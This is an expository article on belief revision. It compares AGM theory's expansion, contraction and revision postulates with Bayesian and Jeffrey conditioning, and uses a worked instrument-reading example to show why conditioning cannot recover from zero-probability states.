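# AGM belief revision, Jeffrey conditioning and recovery from zero probability

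## Two ways to represent belief, and the problem of withdrawn evidence

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its opinions in response to new information, especially information that contradicts something the reasoner already accepts. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists use two kinds of model. In one, beliefs are a set of sentences, and the reasoner either accepts a sentence or does not. In the other, beliefs come in degrees, measured by a probability function. The dominant theory of accepted sentences is AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Bayesian epistemology studies degrees of belief, and its standard rule for learning is conditioning. On learning something for certain, the reasoner discards every possibility that conflicts with it and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

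People often treat a claim as settled and later find that it was wrong. AGM theory has an operation for this, but standard probability theory does not. Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, calls the adoption of a full belief in the standard Bayesian model irreversible, since no later revision can remove it. Hansson considers this unrealistic and sees it as the reason the two theories do not fit together.

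The theories developed separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the study of accepted beliefs to computer science and philosophy. Computer scientists needed procedures for updating databases, and in 1979 Jon Doyle built "truth maintenance" systems, which keep track of the reasons for each belief. Among philosophers, Isaac Levi posed many of the central problems in the 1970s. Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject from changes in legal codes, where a legislature that removes a provision has to decide what else to remove with it, and Gärdenfors came from the logic of "if" sentences. Their joint paper, *On the logic of theory change* (1985), deals with contracting a theory to eliminate a proposition and revising it to introduce one.

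In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey objected to the assumption that learning always means becoming certain of some sentence. He restated the objection in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, saying that people often cannot formulate any sentence on which they would be prepared to condition. Decades earlier, Frank Ramsey had made a similar complaint about cases where someone thinks she remembers something but is not sure. Jeffrey's remedy, now known as Jeffrey conditioning, was a rule for evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. According to *The kinematics of belief and desire*, he considered it one of his two most important contributions to philosophy. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson took firm acceptance for granted and studied how to undo it, whereas Jeffrey wanted a way of learning that did not require it.

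### The instrument example

One example will serve throughout. A researcher is interested in a hypothesis, *h*, and an instrument reading bears on it. Let *r* be the sentence "the reading was high". An assistant reports *r*, but later says that the report was wrong.

Before any report, the researcher's degrees of belief are these:

- P(r and h) = 0.4
- P(r and not-h) = 0.1
- P(not-r and h) = 0.1
- P(not-r and not-h) = 0.4

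The reading and the hypothesis each have probability 0.5, and they tend to go together. The researcher wants to accept *r* when the first message comes, reason from it, and be able to give it up when the second one comes. The researcher's final opinions should follow from the opinions held before and what the assistant said, not from new numbers made up on the spot.

### Worlds, sentences and belief sets

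The four lines of the prior correspond to four possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be, settling every proposition under consideration, and the last three words carry most of the weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* recommends against picturing a world as the total history of some alternative reality. A world need specify only the features that matter in the context. Here those are the reading and the hypothesis, and the colour of the instrument's casing is not among them. (Nor, it is worth noticing, is anything that the assistant said.)

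A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. The proposition that *r* expresses contains two worlds, "r and h" and "r and not-h". One proposition entails another, or has it as a logical consequence, when every world in the first is also in the second. For example, *r* entails "r or h", which is true in three of the four worlds. A sentence is a piece of language that expresses a proposition, and different sentences can express the same one, as *r* and "not not-r" do. Most theories in this field require a reasoner to treat such sentences alike. Genin remarks in *Full & Partial Belief* that, under this requirement, it makes no significant difference whether one takes sentences or propositions as the things believed.

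Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of a set of sentences A. A belief set is a consistent set of sentences K that contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K). If the researcher accepts only *r*, the belief set is Cn({r}). It contains *r*, "r or h", "if h then r" and infinitely many other sentences, but neither *h* nor not-h, because the researcher suspends judgement about *h*.

Sets of worlds represent these infinite belief sets compactly. Voorbraak explains in *Probabilistic Belief Change* (1999) that a language with n basic sentences has 2ⁿ worlds, and that each belief set corresponds to the set of worlds consistent with it. With two basic sentences there are four worlds, which have fifteen non-empty subsets, so the researcher has fifteen possible belief sets. The weakest, Cn(∅), contains only logical truths and leaves all four worlds open. The four strongest each leave a single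 world open and so settle the truth of every sentence in the language. Adding beliefs removes worlds, and giving up beliefs brings worlds back.

No actual person believes all the consequences of what she believes. Levi defends the idealisation, as both encyclopedia entries report, by reading a belief set as the sentences that the agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has thought of them. This saves the principle but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, changes what the theory is about.

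AGM theory describes three changes to a belief set. Expansion adds a sentence and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence without adding its negation. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever must go to keep the result consistent.

### Probabilities, and the beliefs they determine

A probability function P assigns each sentence a non-negative number. Logical truths receive 1, and when two sentences cannot both be true, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. In a finite example like this one, the probabilities of the four worlds determine the probability of every sentence.

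The conditional probability of *h* given *r* is the share of *r*'s probability that lies in worlds where *h* also holds:

P(h | r) = P(r and h) / P(r) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The same calculation for not-r gives P(h | not-r) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If the condition has probability 0, the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no value.

The pair *r*, not-*r* is a partition, meaning a set of propositions, called cells, exactly one of which must be true. The four worlds taken singly form a finer partition. The pair *r*, *h* is not a partition, since both could be true or both false. Partitions are useful because a proposition's overall probability is the average of its probabilities given each cell, weighted by how probable each cell is. For the hypothesis this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, as it should.

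A full belief is a proposition accepted without doubt, which in a standard probability model means one with probability 1. Voorbraak calls the set of all sentences with probability 1 the "top" of the probability function. The top is always a belief set. If two sentences each have probability 1, each has probability 0 of being false, so the probability that at least one is false is also 0 and their conjunction has probability 1. Anything that follows from a sentence is true in every world where that sentence is true, so it is at least as probable. A contradiction has probability 0, so the set is consistent.

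The support of the probability function determines the same belief set. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) defines the support as the smallest set with probability 1, which in a finite case is the set of worlds with positive probability. A sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is true in every world in the support. The researcher's prior gives all four worlds positive probability, so its support contains all four and its top is Cn(∅). Before the report, then, the researcher has no full beliefs about the reading or the hypothesis.

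Many probability functions share a top. One that gives each world 0.25 has the same support as the researcher's prior, and so does one that gives "r and h" 0.97 and the other three worlds 0.01 each. Someone with the second function is 98 per cent confident of the hypothesis but, by this standard, believes neither it nor its negation. Infinitely many probability functions map to only fifteen belief sets, which omit how likely the open worlds are relative to each other.

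The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three objections by Roorda to identifying full belief with probability 1. First, people fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States, but they are less sure of it than of the tautology that he either was or was not a president, and on this view both have the same probability. Second, someone who gave the first claim probability 1 should accept a bet that pays a dollar if it is true and costs a million if it is false, which few sensible believers would do. Third, and most important here, a reasonable person thinks she may have to give up some of her beliefs, but a proposition with probability 1 keeps that probability through every later conditioning. The obvious alternative is to let full belief begin at some threshold below 1, but Genin finds formidable problems there too, which a later section discusses.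 Until then, full belief means probability 1, because the difficulty about withdrawal is sharpest in that setting.

### Accepting the report and taking it back

When the assistant first reports a high reading, the two kinds of model agree. Expanding Cn(∅) by *r* gives the belief set Cn({r}). Conditioning the prior on *r* gives the following probabilities.

| World | Before the report | After conditioning on r |
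|---|---|---|
| r and h | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| r and not-h | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| not-r and h | 0.1 | 0 |
| not-r and not-h | 0.4 | 0 |

The support has shrunk to the two worlds where the reading was high, and the top of the new function is Cn({r}), the same set that expansion produced. Voorbraak shows more generally that whenever the new sentence has positive probability, conditioning and then taking the top gives the same result as taking the top and then expanding. The probability model also gives the hypothesis's new probability, which is 0.8.

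The second message is harder, partly because "the report was wrong" can mean two things. The assistant may mean that the reading was not high. The probability of the hypothesis should then fall to 0.2, judged by the prior. Or she may mean only that the report was worthless, for example because she looked at the wrong gauge and has no idea what the right one showed. The researcher has then lost a reason and gained no new one, so the probability should return to 0.5. In AGM terms, the first case calls for a revision by not-*r* and the second for a contraction by *r*. A satisfactory method should give these two figures if the prior was sensible.

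In both cases the message bears on the hypothesis only through the reading. Genin describes John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of reason to give up a belief that rests on another belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, while an undercutting defeater, in Genin's account, is a reason to think the supporting belief false. A separate experiment that gave evidence against *h* would be a rebutting defeater, and news that the reading was not high is an undercutting one. Pollock complained that formal theories of revisable reasoning often handle undercutting badly because they do not represent the structure of a person's reasons. His complaint applies here too, since neither the set Cn({r}) nor the right-hand column of the table records that *r* rests on the assistant's word.

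Conditioning cannot process the second message on either reading. It has no step for dropping a certainty, and conditioning on not-r requires dividing 0 by 0. The right-hand column is a zero-probability state, meaning that it gives probability 0 to something that is possible and may later be learned.

Such states raise two separate questions. The first is how to avoid creating the zeros. The researcher could treat the report as inconclusive and raise the probability of *r* to 0.95, say, leaving 0.05 on not-*r*, which later evidence can increase. Jeffrey conditioning is a systematic way to do this. The researcher could also enlarge the set of worlds so that each world specifies both what the assistant said and what the instrument showed, and then condition on the assistant having made the report. This requires an opinion about the assistant's reliability, but as long as that opinion allows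 for error, the probability of *r* never reaches 1.

The other question is how to leave a state that already contains zeros, when such precautions no longer help. Jeffrey's rule, as Voorbraak and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both define it, applies only to partitions whose cells all have positive prior probability, so it can't be applied to the partition {r, not-r} once not-r has probability 0.

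Backtracking means giving up an earlier full belief and restoring the alternatives it had excluded, and it needs information that the present probabilities no longer contain. A colleague could have a prior that agrees with the researcher's about the worlds where *r* holds but gives 0.25 to each of the other two, making the colleague's P(h | not-r) 0.5 rather than 0.2. After both condition on *r*, they assign the same probabilities to the four worlds: 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. If the reading turns out not to have been high, the researcher's probability for *h* should become 0.2 and the colleague's 0.5. No rule that uses only their present probabilities and the new message can give both of them the right answer.

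AGM revision does let the researcher, when told that not-r, move from the corresponding belief set, Cn({r}), to a consistent set that contains not-r. But the original belief set and logic alone do not determine whether the new set should also contain h, not-h, or neither, so AGM theory needs something further to make that choice.

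## Revising a set of beliefs by the AGM rules

AGM theory adds an order of preference to a belief set, which determines what the reasoner gives up first. Suppose that the researcher, who has already accepted the high reading, also accepts the hypothesis. The belief set K is then Cn({r, h}), and only one of the four worlds, "r and h", is still open. The assistant then says that the report was wrong.

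### Expansion, and why it is not enough

Expansion only adds, so it needs no preferences. The result of expanding K by a sentence p is:

K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

When expanding K by p, the reasoner keeps only the open worlds in which p is true. If p contradicts K, no open worlds remain, and K + p is the set of all sentences. This is the only inconsistent set that contains all its own consequences, so a researcher who expanded K by not-r could not tell from the result what K had contained.

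Adding a belief that contradicts existing ones requires first giving up at least one of them, and logic does not determine which. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors imagines a database containing four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. Giving up any one of the four would restore consistency. A user who gives up the generalisation about swans still has to decide whether to keep its weaker consequences, such as the claim that all European swans except this one are white.

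Logic alone therefore does not define revision or contraction. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson instead laid down postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable operation should meet. They also described procedures for carrying out the operations, and proved that these procedures yield exactly the operations that meet the postulates.

### The eight postulates for revision

K * p is the result of revising K by p. The sign ∈ means "is a member of", ∉ means "is not a member of", and ⊆ means "is included in".

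| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The reasoner accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add. |
| Vacuity | If not-p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K * p | If p is consistent with the old beliefs, the reasoner keeps them all. |
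| Consistency | K * p is consistent unless p is a contradiction | Only an impossible input leads to inconsistency. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, then K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K * (p and q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Revising by both sentences adds nothing beyond revising by p and then expanding by q. |
| Subexpansion | If not-q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p and q) | If q is consistent with the result of revising by p, the two routes agree. |

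Inclusion and vacuity together make revision the same as expansion whenever the new sentence is consistent with K. Superexpansion and subexpansion concern compound inputs, and Hans Rott found a more intuitive equivalent for them. Under it, someone who learns "p or q" should end up with the beliefs that learning p alone would have produced, those that learning q alone would have produced, or the beliefs common to both sets.

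Gärdenfors motivates the postulates by what he calls informational economy: information takes effort to acquire, so a reasoner should not discard it without need. But the postulates enforce this only weakly. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, point out that an "amnesic" policy satisfies all of them. Under this policy, a reasoner expands K when the input is consistent with it, and otherwise keeps only the input and its consequences. If a correction about one gauge contradicted a researcher's beliefs, she would then lose every belief that didn't follow from the correction, including those unrelated to the gauge. The reasoner's preferences have to exclude the bad policies that the postulates allow.

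### Contraction, and the two identities

K ÷ p is the result of contracting K by p. Six basic postulates govern it, and four of them need little comment. The result contains all its own consequences (closure), and it contains nothing new (inclusion: K ÷ p ⊆ K). If p was not in K, nothing changes (vacuity). Equivalent sentences get the same treatment (extensionality). The other two are these:

- Success: p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth.
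- Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Under the recovery postulate, a reasoner who removes p and then adds it back regains every original belief. Two supplementary postulates cover contraction by a conjunction. First, any belief that survives contraction by p alone and contraction by q alone also survives contraction by "p and q". Second, if contraction by "p and q" removes p, any belief that survives it also survives contraction by p alone.

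Either operation can serve to define the other. The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, builds revision out of contraction:

K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

The reasoner first makes room for p by withdrawing its negation, then adds p. The Harper identity, named after William Harper, goes the other way:

K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * not-p)

The reasoner works out what she would believe on learning that p was false, and keeps the old beliefs that would survive. Gärdenfors shows that if a contraction operation satisfies the eight contraction postulates, the Levi identity turns it into a revision operation that satisfies the eight revision postulates, and that the Harper identity does the reverse. The proof for the Levi identity does not use the recovery postulate, and this becomes important below.

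### Partial meet contraction

The procedure that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson introduced in 1985 has three steps. Suppose the researcher wants to contract Cn({r, h}) by r.

The researcher first finds the remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply r. Treating one not-r world as possible again is enough to stop believing r, and readmitting only one gives up as little as possible. Each of the two not-r worlds therefore yields one remainder. Readmitting "not-r and h" gives Cn({h}), and readmitting "not-r and not-h" gives Cn({r if and only if h}).

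Next, a selection function picks the remainder or remainders most worth keeping. Finally, the researcher takes the intersection of the selected remainders, which is the set of sentences they all contain. The last column of the table gives the corresponding revision, obtained with the Levi identity.

| Remainders selected | Beliefs after contracting by r | Beliefs after revising by not-r |
|---|---|---|
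| Cn({h}) only | h | not-r and h |
| Cn({r if and only if h}) only | r if and only if h | not-r and not-h |
| Both | if r then h | not-r |

The intersection step is needed because a single remainder preserves too much information. Alchourrón and Makinson tried using a single remainder, a policy called maxichoice contraction, and found that whenever the new sentence contradicts K, the resulting revision leaves the reasoner with an opinion on every question in the language. A researcher who had never considered whether it was raining in Lima would acquire a view on it by correcting a gauge reading. The opposite policy, full meet contraction, selects every remainder and produces the amnesic revision.

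Partial meet contraction covers everything between these extremes. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if some selection function generates it. The operation also satisfies the two supplementary postulates if and only if it can be generated by a selection function that always picks the best remainders according to a single transitive preference.

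### Ordering the worlds by plausibility

A preference among remainders is hard to picture, but Adam Grove showed in 1988 that one can replace it with a preference among worlds. He placed the worlds K leaves open at the centre of a set of nested spheres, with less plausible worlds further out. Equivalently, one can order the worlds by plausibility. Any two worlds are comparable, ties are allowed, and if one world is at least as plausible as a second and the second as a third, the first is at least as plausible as the third. Katsuno and Mendelzon, who gave a version for finite languages in 1991, call the ordering "faithful" to K if all the worlds K leaves open tie and rank above all the rest.

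The rules for changing beliefs are then short:

- To revise by p, believe what is true in all the most plausible p-worlds.
- To contract by p, keep the open worlds and readmit the most plausible not-p worlds.

According to Grove's theorem, as stated in *Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013), every ordering of this kind yields a revision operation that satisfies the eight postulates, and every such operation comes from an ordering of this kind.

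The ordering satisfies the postulates. The rule selects only p-worlds, which gives success. If p is possible, some p-worlds are the most plausible, which gives consistency. If p is true in some of the worlds that K leaves open, those are the most plausible p-worlds, which gives inclusion and vacuity. If q is true in some of the most plausible p-worlds, those are also the most plausible worlds for "p and q", which gives the last two postulates. We can also recover the ordering from the revision operation. To compare two worlds in a finite language, we revise by the sentence that is true in only those two. If only one world is open afterwards, it is the more plausible, and if both are, they tie.

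Katsuno and Mendelzon's proof covers only propositional logic with finitely many basic sentences. Sauerwald and co-authors (2021) extended the approach to every logic with a classical model-based semantics, so the result is not limited to simple examples like this one.

Suppose that the researcher orders the worlds as follows:

1. r and h
2. not-r and not-h
3. r and not-h; not-r and h (tied)

This fits the original probabilities, which gave "not-r and not-h" 0.4 and the two worlds in the bottom row 0.1 each. If the assistant now says that the reading was not high, the researcher revises by not-r. The most plausible not-r world is "not-r and not-h", so the researcher comes to believe both not-r and not-h. If the assistant says only that she looked at the wrong gauge, the researcher contracts by r, which readmits "not-r and not-h" alongside "r and h". The researcher then has no opinion about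 the reading or the hypothesis, but still believes that r holds if and only if h does.

These results satisfy both the Levi and Harper identities. For the Levi identity, adding not-r to "r if and only if h" gives "not-r and not-h". For the Harper identity, the sentences common to Cn({r, h}) and Cn({not-r, not-h}) are the consequences of "r if and only if h".

Backtracking succeeds here because the ordering ranks the three worlds that the researcher has already excluded. K does not distinguish between them, and neither would a probability function that was certain of "r and h", since it would give each of them probability 0. The colleague whose prior gave the two not-r worlds equal probability could have the same belief set, but would rank those two worlds equally and so would have no opinion about the hypothesis on learning not-r.

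However, the ordering is only comparative. Under the researcher's prior, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 if the reading is not high, but AGM revision produces a full belief that the hypothesis is false. Ranking functions, explained in a later section, add numerical distances between the levels.

### The dispute over recovery

Oddly, the contraction leaves the researcher with a full belief in "r if and only if h", even though the report that led to it turned out to be worthless. Before any report, the researcher did not accept this claim, and the prior gave it a probability of only 0.8.

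Recovery requires half of this new belief, "if *r* then *h*", because *h* was in K and adding *r* back to the contracted set must restore *h*. The other half, "if *h* then *r*", comes from the researcher's ordering, which ranks "not-*r* and *h*" too low for it to return. A different ordering could remove "if *h* then *r*" but not "if *r* then *h*", because AGM contraction by *r* readmits only worlds where *r* is false and so cannot readmit "*r* and not-*h*".

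Recovery can seem harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again, and who seems to be back where she began. But it also gives cases where recovery leads to absurd results:

- A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. A reliable source then says that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, the reader must again believe in both the son and the daughter.
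- Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and hence a criminal. She withdraws the belief that he is a criminal, and the belief about murder goes with it. Later she learns that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so by recovery she must conclude that he is a mass murderer.
- Someone who believes that a coin landed heads, and so that someone tossed it, wants to consider whether it would have landed heads if tossed. She removes the belief in the toss and reinstates it, and by recovery "heads" comes back too.

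All three cases arise because recovery requires the reasoner to keep "if p then q" for every q in K when she withdraws p, even if she accepted that conditional only because she accepted q.

A defender of recovery can answer that the reader lost her belief because she learned that the book was a novel. An accurate model would have her revise by "the book is a novel", and recovery does not restrict revision. The defender can say the same about the instrument. If the worlds also specified which gauge the assistant had looked at, the researcher could revise by "she looked at the wrong gauge" and might then return to having no opinion about how *r* and *h* are related. This is a good answer, but a defender who gives it concedes that contraction by a bare sentence is a poor model of how people usually lose beliefs. The answer also doesn't apply to the coin, where the person learns nothing.

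Dropping recovery, the obvious alternative, has turned out to be difficult. One proposal replaced it with a condition that looks much weaker: the reasoner may give up a belief only if it contributes in some way to her believing p. For belief sets, this condition implies recovery. Another proposal, which Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied under the name "severe withdrawal", treats as possible every world at least as plausible as the most plausible not-p world, including worlds where p is true. It violates recovery, but it implausibly implies that, of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she must lose the second belief when she gives up the first, or lose the first when she gives up the second. The encyclopedia entry, revised in July 2026,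 still lists as an open problem finding a plausible contraction that does not satisfy recovery for belief sets.

Another solution is to change what the reasoner contracts. A belief base is the set of sentences that the reasoner holds in their own right, without everything that follows from them. A researcher with the base {r, h} who withdraws *r* is left with *h*. One with the base {r, r if and only if h} is left with the biconditional. The two bases have the same consequences, so in AGM theory both researchers have the same K and can differ only in their selection functions. Contraction of bases does not satisfy recovery, and it handles the coin example correctly. If the base contains "someone tossed the coin" and "it landed heads", withdrawing the first sentence removes both, and adding it back restores only the first.

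The dispute over recovery makes no difference to revision. Recovery adds conditionals such as "if r then h" to the contraction by r, but these follow from not-r anyway. Gärdenfors reports a theorem of Rott's that severe withdrawal and ordinary AGM contraction yield identical revisions through the Levi identity. The dispute therefore matters to the researcher only if the assistant says that her report was worthless, not if she says that the reading was not high.

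### Must the reasoner accept what is new and keep what is old?

The success postulate for revision requires the researcher to believe the latest message, even though the assistant has already made one mistake and the correction could be wrong too. The encyclopedia entry calls success the most controversial of the basic revision postulates, since a reasonable person may find some claims so implausible that nothing would make her believe them. Success for contraction faces a similar objection, because people will not give up some beliefs that are not logical truths.

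Several theories relax the requirement. In Makinson's screened revision, the reasoner has a set of core beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. In selective revision, she may accept only part of the input. These changes leave most of AGM theory intact, since the reasoner decides what to accept and then revises by it in the usual way. One can therefore read success as a convention that the input p is whatever the reasoner has decided to accept, though this leaves open how she should decide.

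Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* describes an apparent counterexample to vacuity, adapted from Robert Stalnaker, although vacuity seems safer because it only tells the reasoner to keep beliefs that the new sentence does not contradict. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. Unsure whether both are Italian or both French, she suspends judgement about the two of them but still believes that Satie is French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is consistent with her current beliefs, since all three could be French, so by vacuity she must keep her belief about Satie and conclude that all three are French. But she might reasonably wonder whether all three are Italian. That would overturn two of her original beliefs instead of one, which is some reason to prefer the French answer, but it hardly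 seems irrational to leave the question open.

Lin also asks whom the postulates apply to. Suppose someone once dropped a belief for no good reason and remembers doing so. When new and unrelated information arrives, vacuity requires her to preserve the result of her mistake, though it would be better to correct it. Most theorists respond by treating the postulates as conditions on a perfectly rational agent who has never violated them. Lin calls this a debt because the theory must still explain what its ideal implies for everyone else.

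### Revising more than once

The researcher began with a belief set and an ordering, but the AGM rules give only a new belief set. After the revision by not-*r*, "not-*r* and not-*h*" is at the top of the ordering, and the postulates do not determine how the other three worlds should rank. If the assistant's third report is that the reading was high after all, the researcher could believe *h*, not-*h* or neither without violating any of the eight postulates. Huber describes the remedy with a principle that Gärdenfors and Rott call categorical matching, by which a revision should return the same kind of object it started from, here a belief set together with an ordering.

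Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four further postulates in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*. In the table below, the reasoner learns p and then q, and K stands for the whole belief state, including the ordering. An equation means that two states contain the same beliefs.

| Postulate | Condition | Effect of learning p on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q entails p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | The p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
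| DP2 | If q entails not-p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | The not-p worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| DP3 | If p ∈ K * q, then p ∈ (K * p) * q | A p-world that was more plausible than a not-p world remains so. |
| DP4 | If not-p ∉ K * q, then not-p ∉ (K * p) * q | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a not-p world remains so. |

The belief state must include the ordering. Suppose two people reach the same belief set by learning p from different starting points. If they later learn something that contradicts p, DP2 requires each to revise as she would have from her own starting point. Their new beliefs can therefore differ, so revision can't be a function of the belief set alone. Katsuno and Mendelzon had made the ordering depend only on the belief set, and Jin and Thielscher credit Freund and Lehmann with first noticing that this conflicts with DP2.

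Under DP2, the assistant's third message has a definite and sensible result. Learning *r* after not-*r* leads to the same beliefs as learning *r* in the original state, where the researcher already believed it, so the researcher returns to "r and h".

The four postulates still leave some freedom, because they do not fix how far the worlds consistent with the new sentence move up. Craig Boutilier's natural revision moves only the most plausible of them to the top and changes nothing else. Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision moves all of them above all the others. After the researcher revises by not-r, the two methods produce these orderings:

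| Level | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not-r and not-h | not-r and not-h |
| 2 | r and h | not-r and h |
| 3 | r and not-h; not-r and h | r and h |
| 4 | (none) | r and not-h |

Suppose a separate experiment then establishes the hypothesis. Under natural revision, the best world where *h* is true is "r and h", so the researcher decides that the reading was high after all and disregards the assistant's correction. Under lexicographic revision, the best such world is "not-r and h", so the researcher still accepts the correction.

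Both methods have unwelcome consequences in other cases. Darwiche and Pearl describe an observer who takes an animal for a bird, sees that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is not a bird. Under natural revision, the observer must stop believing that it is red. Jin and Thielscher block this result with a postulate of independence, under which a reasoner who learns p and then q still believes p if q alone would not have led her to reject p. They illustrate a problem with lexicographic revision using a woman brought up to believe that liars are not good people. She comes to think that a man is good, and then hears from a reliable friend that he has lied. Lexicographic revision makes her give up the belief she was brought up with and go on thinking the man good, though the opposite choice is at least as reasonable.

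### The objection to the second postulate

Almost everyone accepts DP1, but DP2 is less widely accepted. In *Parallel Belief Revision*, Delgrande and Jin (2012) illustrate the problem with an example about a party. You have no idea who attended. A reliable source tells you that Alice and Bob both did, and later you learn that Alice did not. Since "Alice did not go" contradicts "Alice and Bob both went", DP2 requires you to believe just what you would have believed if you had heard only about Alice's absence. At first all four possible worlds are tied. The report moves "both went" to the top and leaves the other three tied, including the two where Alice stayed at home, so when you learn that she was absent, you lose your belief about Bob. Delgrande and Jin also imagine adding a conjunction of a trillion facts to an empty knowledge base, where correcting one fact would delete all the others.

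In an example of Stalnaker's, DP2 makes the reasoner restore information she had good reason to discard. Two coins lie in two boxes. Two witnesses report that both coins show heads, and then two more reliable witnesses report that both show tails. Finally, the most reliable witness reports that the first coin shows heads. He has no information about the second coin, so the reasoner should still believe that it shows tails. But "the first coin shows heads" contradicts "both show tails", so DP2 requires her to respond as if she had never heard the second pair of witnesses. She goes back to believing that both coins show heads, even though a more reliable witness has contradicted the report that the second coin does.

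Defenders of DP2 argue that if learning p gives no reason to reorder the p-worlds among themselves, it is hard to see why it should reorder the not-p worlds. Jin and Thielscher add that the objection treats a conjunction as two pieces of information, whereas in AGM theory an input is a single piece. If you learned about Alice and about Bob in two separate steps, their independence postulate would preserve your belief about Bob. Delgrande and Jin agree that the case is not clear-cut. If one person told you about both guests and was wrong about Alice, you might reasonably distrust everything they said. Delgrande and Jin's solution lets the reasoner revise by a set of sentences, so learning {a, b} can have different later effects from learning "a and b". When one member of the set turns out to be false, the reasoner keeps the others where she consistently can.

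This rescues the postulate by restricting it to indivisible inputs, but someone then has to decide which inputs are indivisible. That depends on who said what, how reliable they are and whether their errors are connected. Neither a belief set nor an ordering of worlds that specify only the coins includes this information. Stalnaker concludes that little of substance can be said about repeated revision in a theory that cannot represent it. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* attributes the problem to how people apply the theory. After the first two pairs of reports, the ordering ranks "both heads" above either mixed outcome, so the reasoner in effect believes that the coins are correlated, which nothing in the story supports. In the paper's probabilistic model, worlds specify the reports as well as the coins. If the reports are independent and the later witnesses more reliable, conditioning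 on all the reports makes it highly probable that the first coin shows heads and the second tails.

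## Updating by Bayesian conditioning, and how it becomes irreversible

To update on new evidence, an AGM reasoner needs an ordering of worlds as well as a belief set, whereas a Bayesian reasoner needs only a probability function, provided the evidence has positive probability. When the Bayesian learns E for certain, she replaces each P(H) with P(H | E).

In the instrument example, conditioning on *r* left the four worlds with probabilities 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. The proportions within *r* stayed the same, so "r and h" is still four times as probable as "r and not-h". This feature is enough to identify the rule. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, cites a theorem that conditioning on E produces the only probability function that gives every proposition entailing E its old probability divided by P(E).

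David Lewis and Paul Teller gave a betting argument for following the rule. Suppose the researcher's P(h | r) is 0.8, but she plans to move to 0.7 if she learns *r*. A bookmaker who knows this sells her two bets at prices she considers fair. One costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if *r* is true. The other costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if *h* is true, but is refunded if *r* is false. She loses 5 cents whether or not *r* is true. If *r* is false, she loses 5 cents on the first bet and gets her money back on the second. If *r* is true, she wins 5 cents on the first but loses 10 cents on the second, because the bookmaker buys it back for 70 cents, her new fair price.

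Earman has doubts about this argument. David Christensen objected that it shows only that departing from the rule is imprudent, and Dmitri Gallow found that a bookmaker can exploit conditioning itself when the things a person might learn overlap in a certain way. But Earman's main complaint is that the rule gives no guidance once the evidence has probability 0.

### Why later evidence cannot help

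Suppose P(A) = 0 and the reasoner learns some E with positive probability. "A and E" entails A, so it cannot be more probable than A:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) ≤ P(A) / P(E) = 0

If P(A) = 0, then A keeps probability 0 after conditioning on any E with positive probability. If P(A) = 1, then not-A has probability 0 and keeps it, so A keeps probability 1. The same argument applies to every later update.

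Conditioning on E also makes E certain, because P(E | E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1. After conditioning on *r*, the researcher therefore cannot condition on not-*r* or on any sentence that entails it.

Over a series of updates, full beliefs only accumulate. If S is the support of the prior, conditioning on E₁ leaves the support S ∩ E₁, then conditioning on E₂ leaves S ∩ E₁ ∩ E₂, and so on. Each support is included in the one before, so every sentence that was true throughout the old support is true throughout the new one. Hansson calls this the accumulation problem. In AGM terms, conditioning can expand a person's full beliefs but never revise them. With four worlds, a researcher can rule something out at most three times. If she learns *r* and then *h*, only the world where both are true remains, and every sentence in the language has probability 0 or 1. From then on, she either already believes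 what she is told or cannot condition on it.

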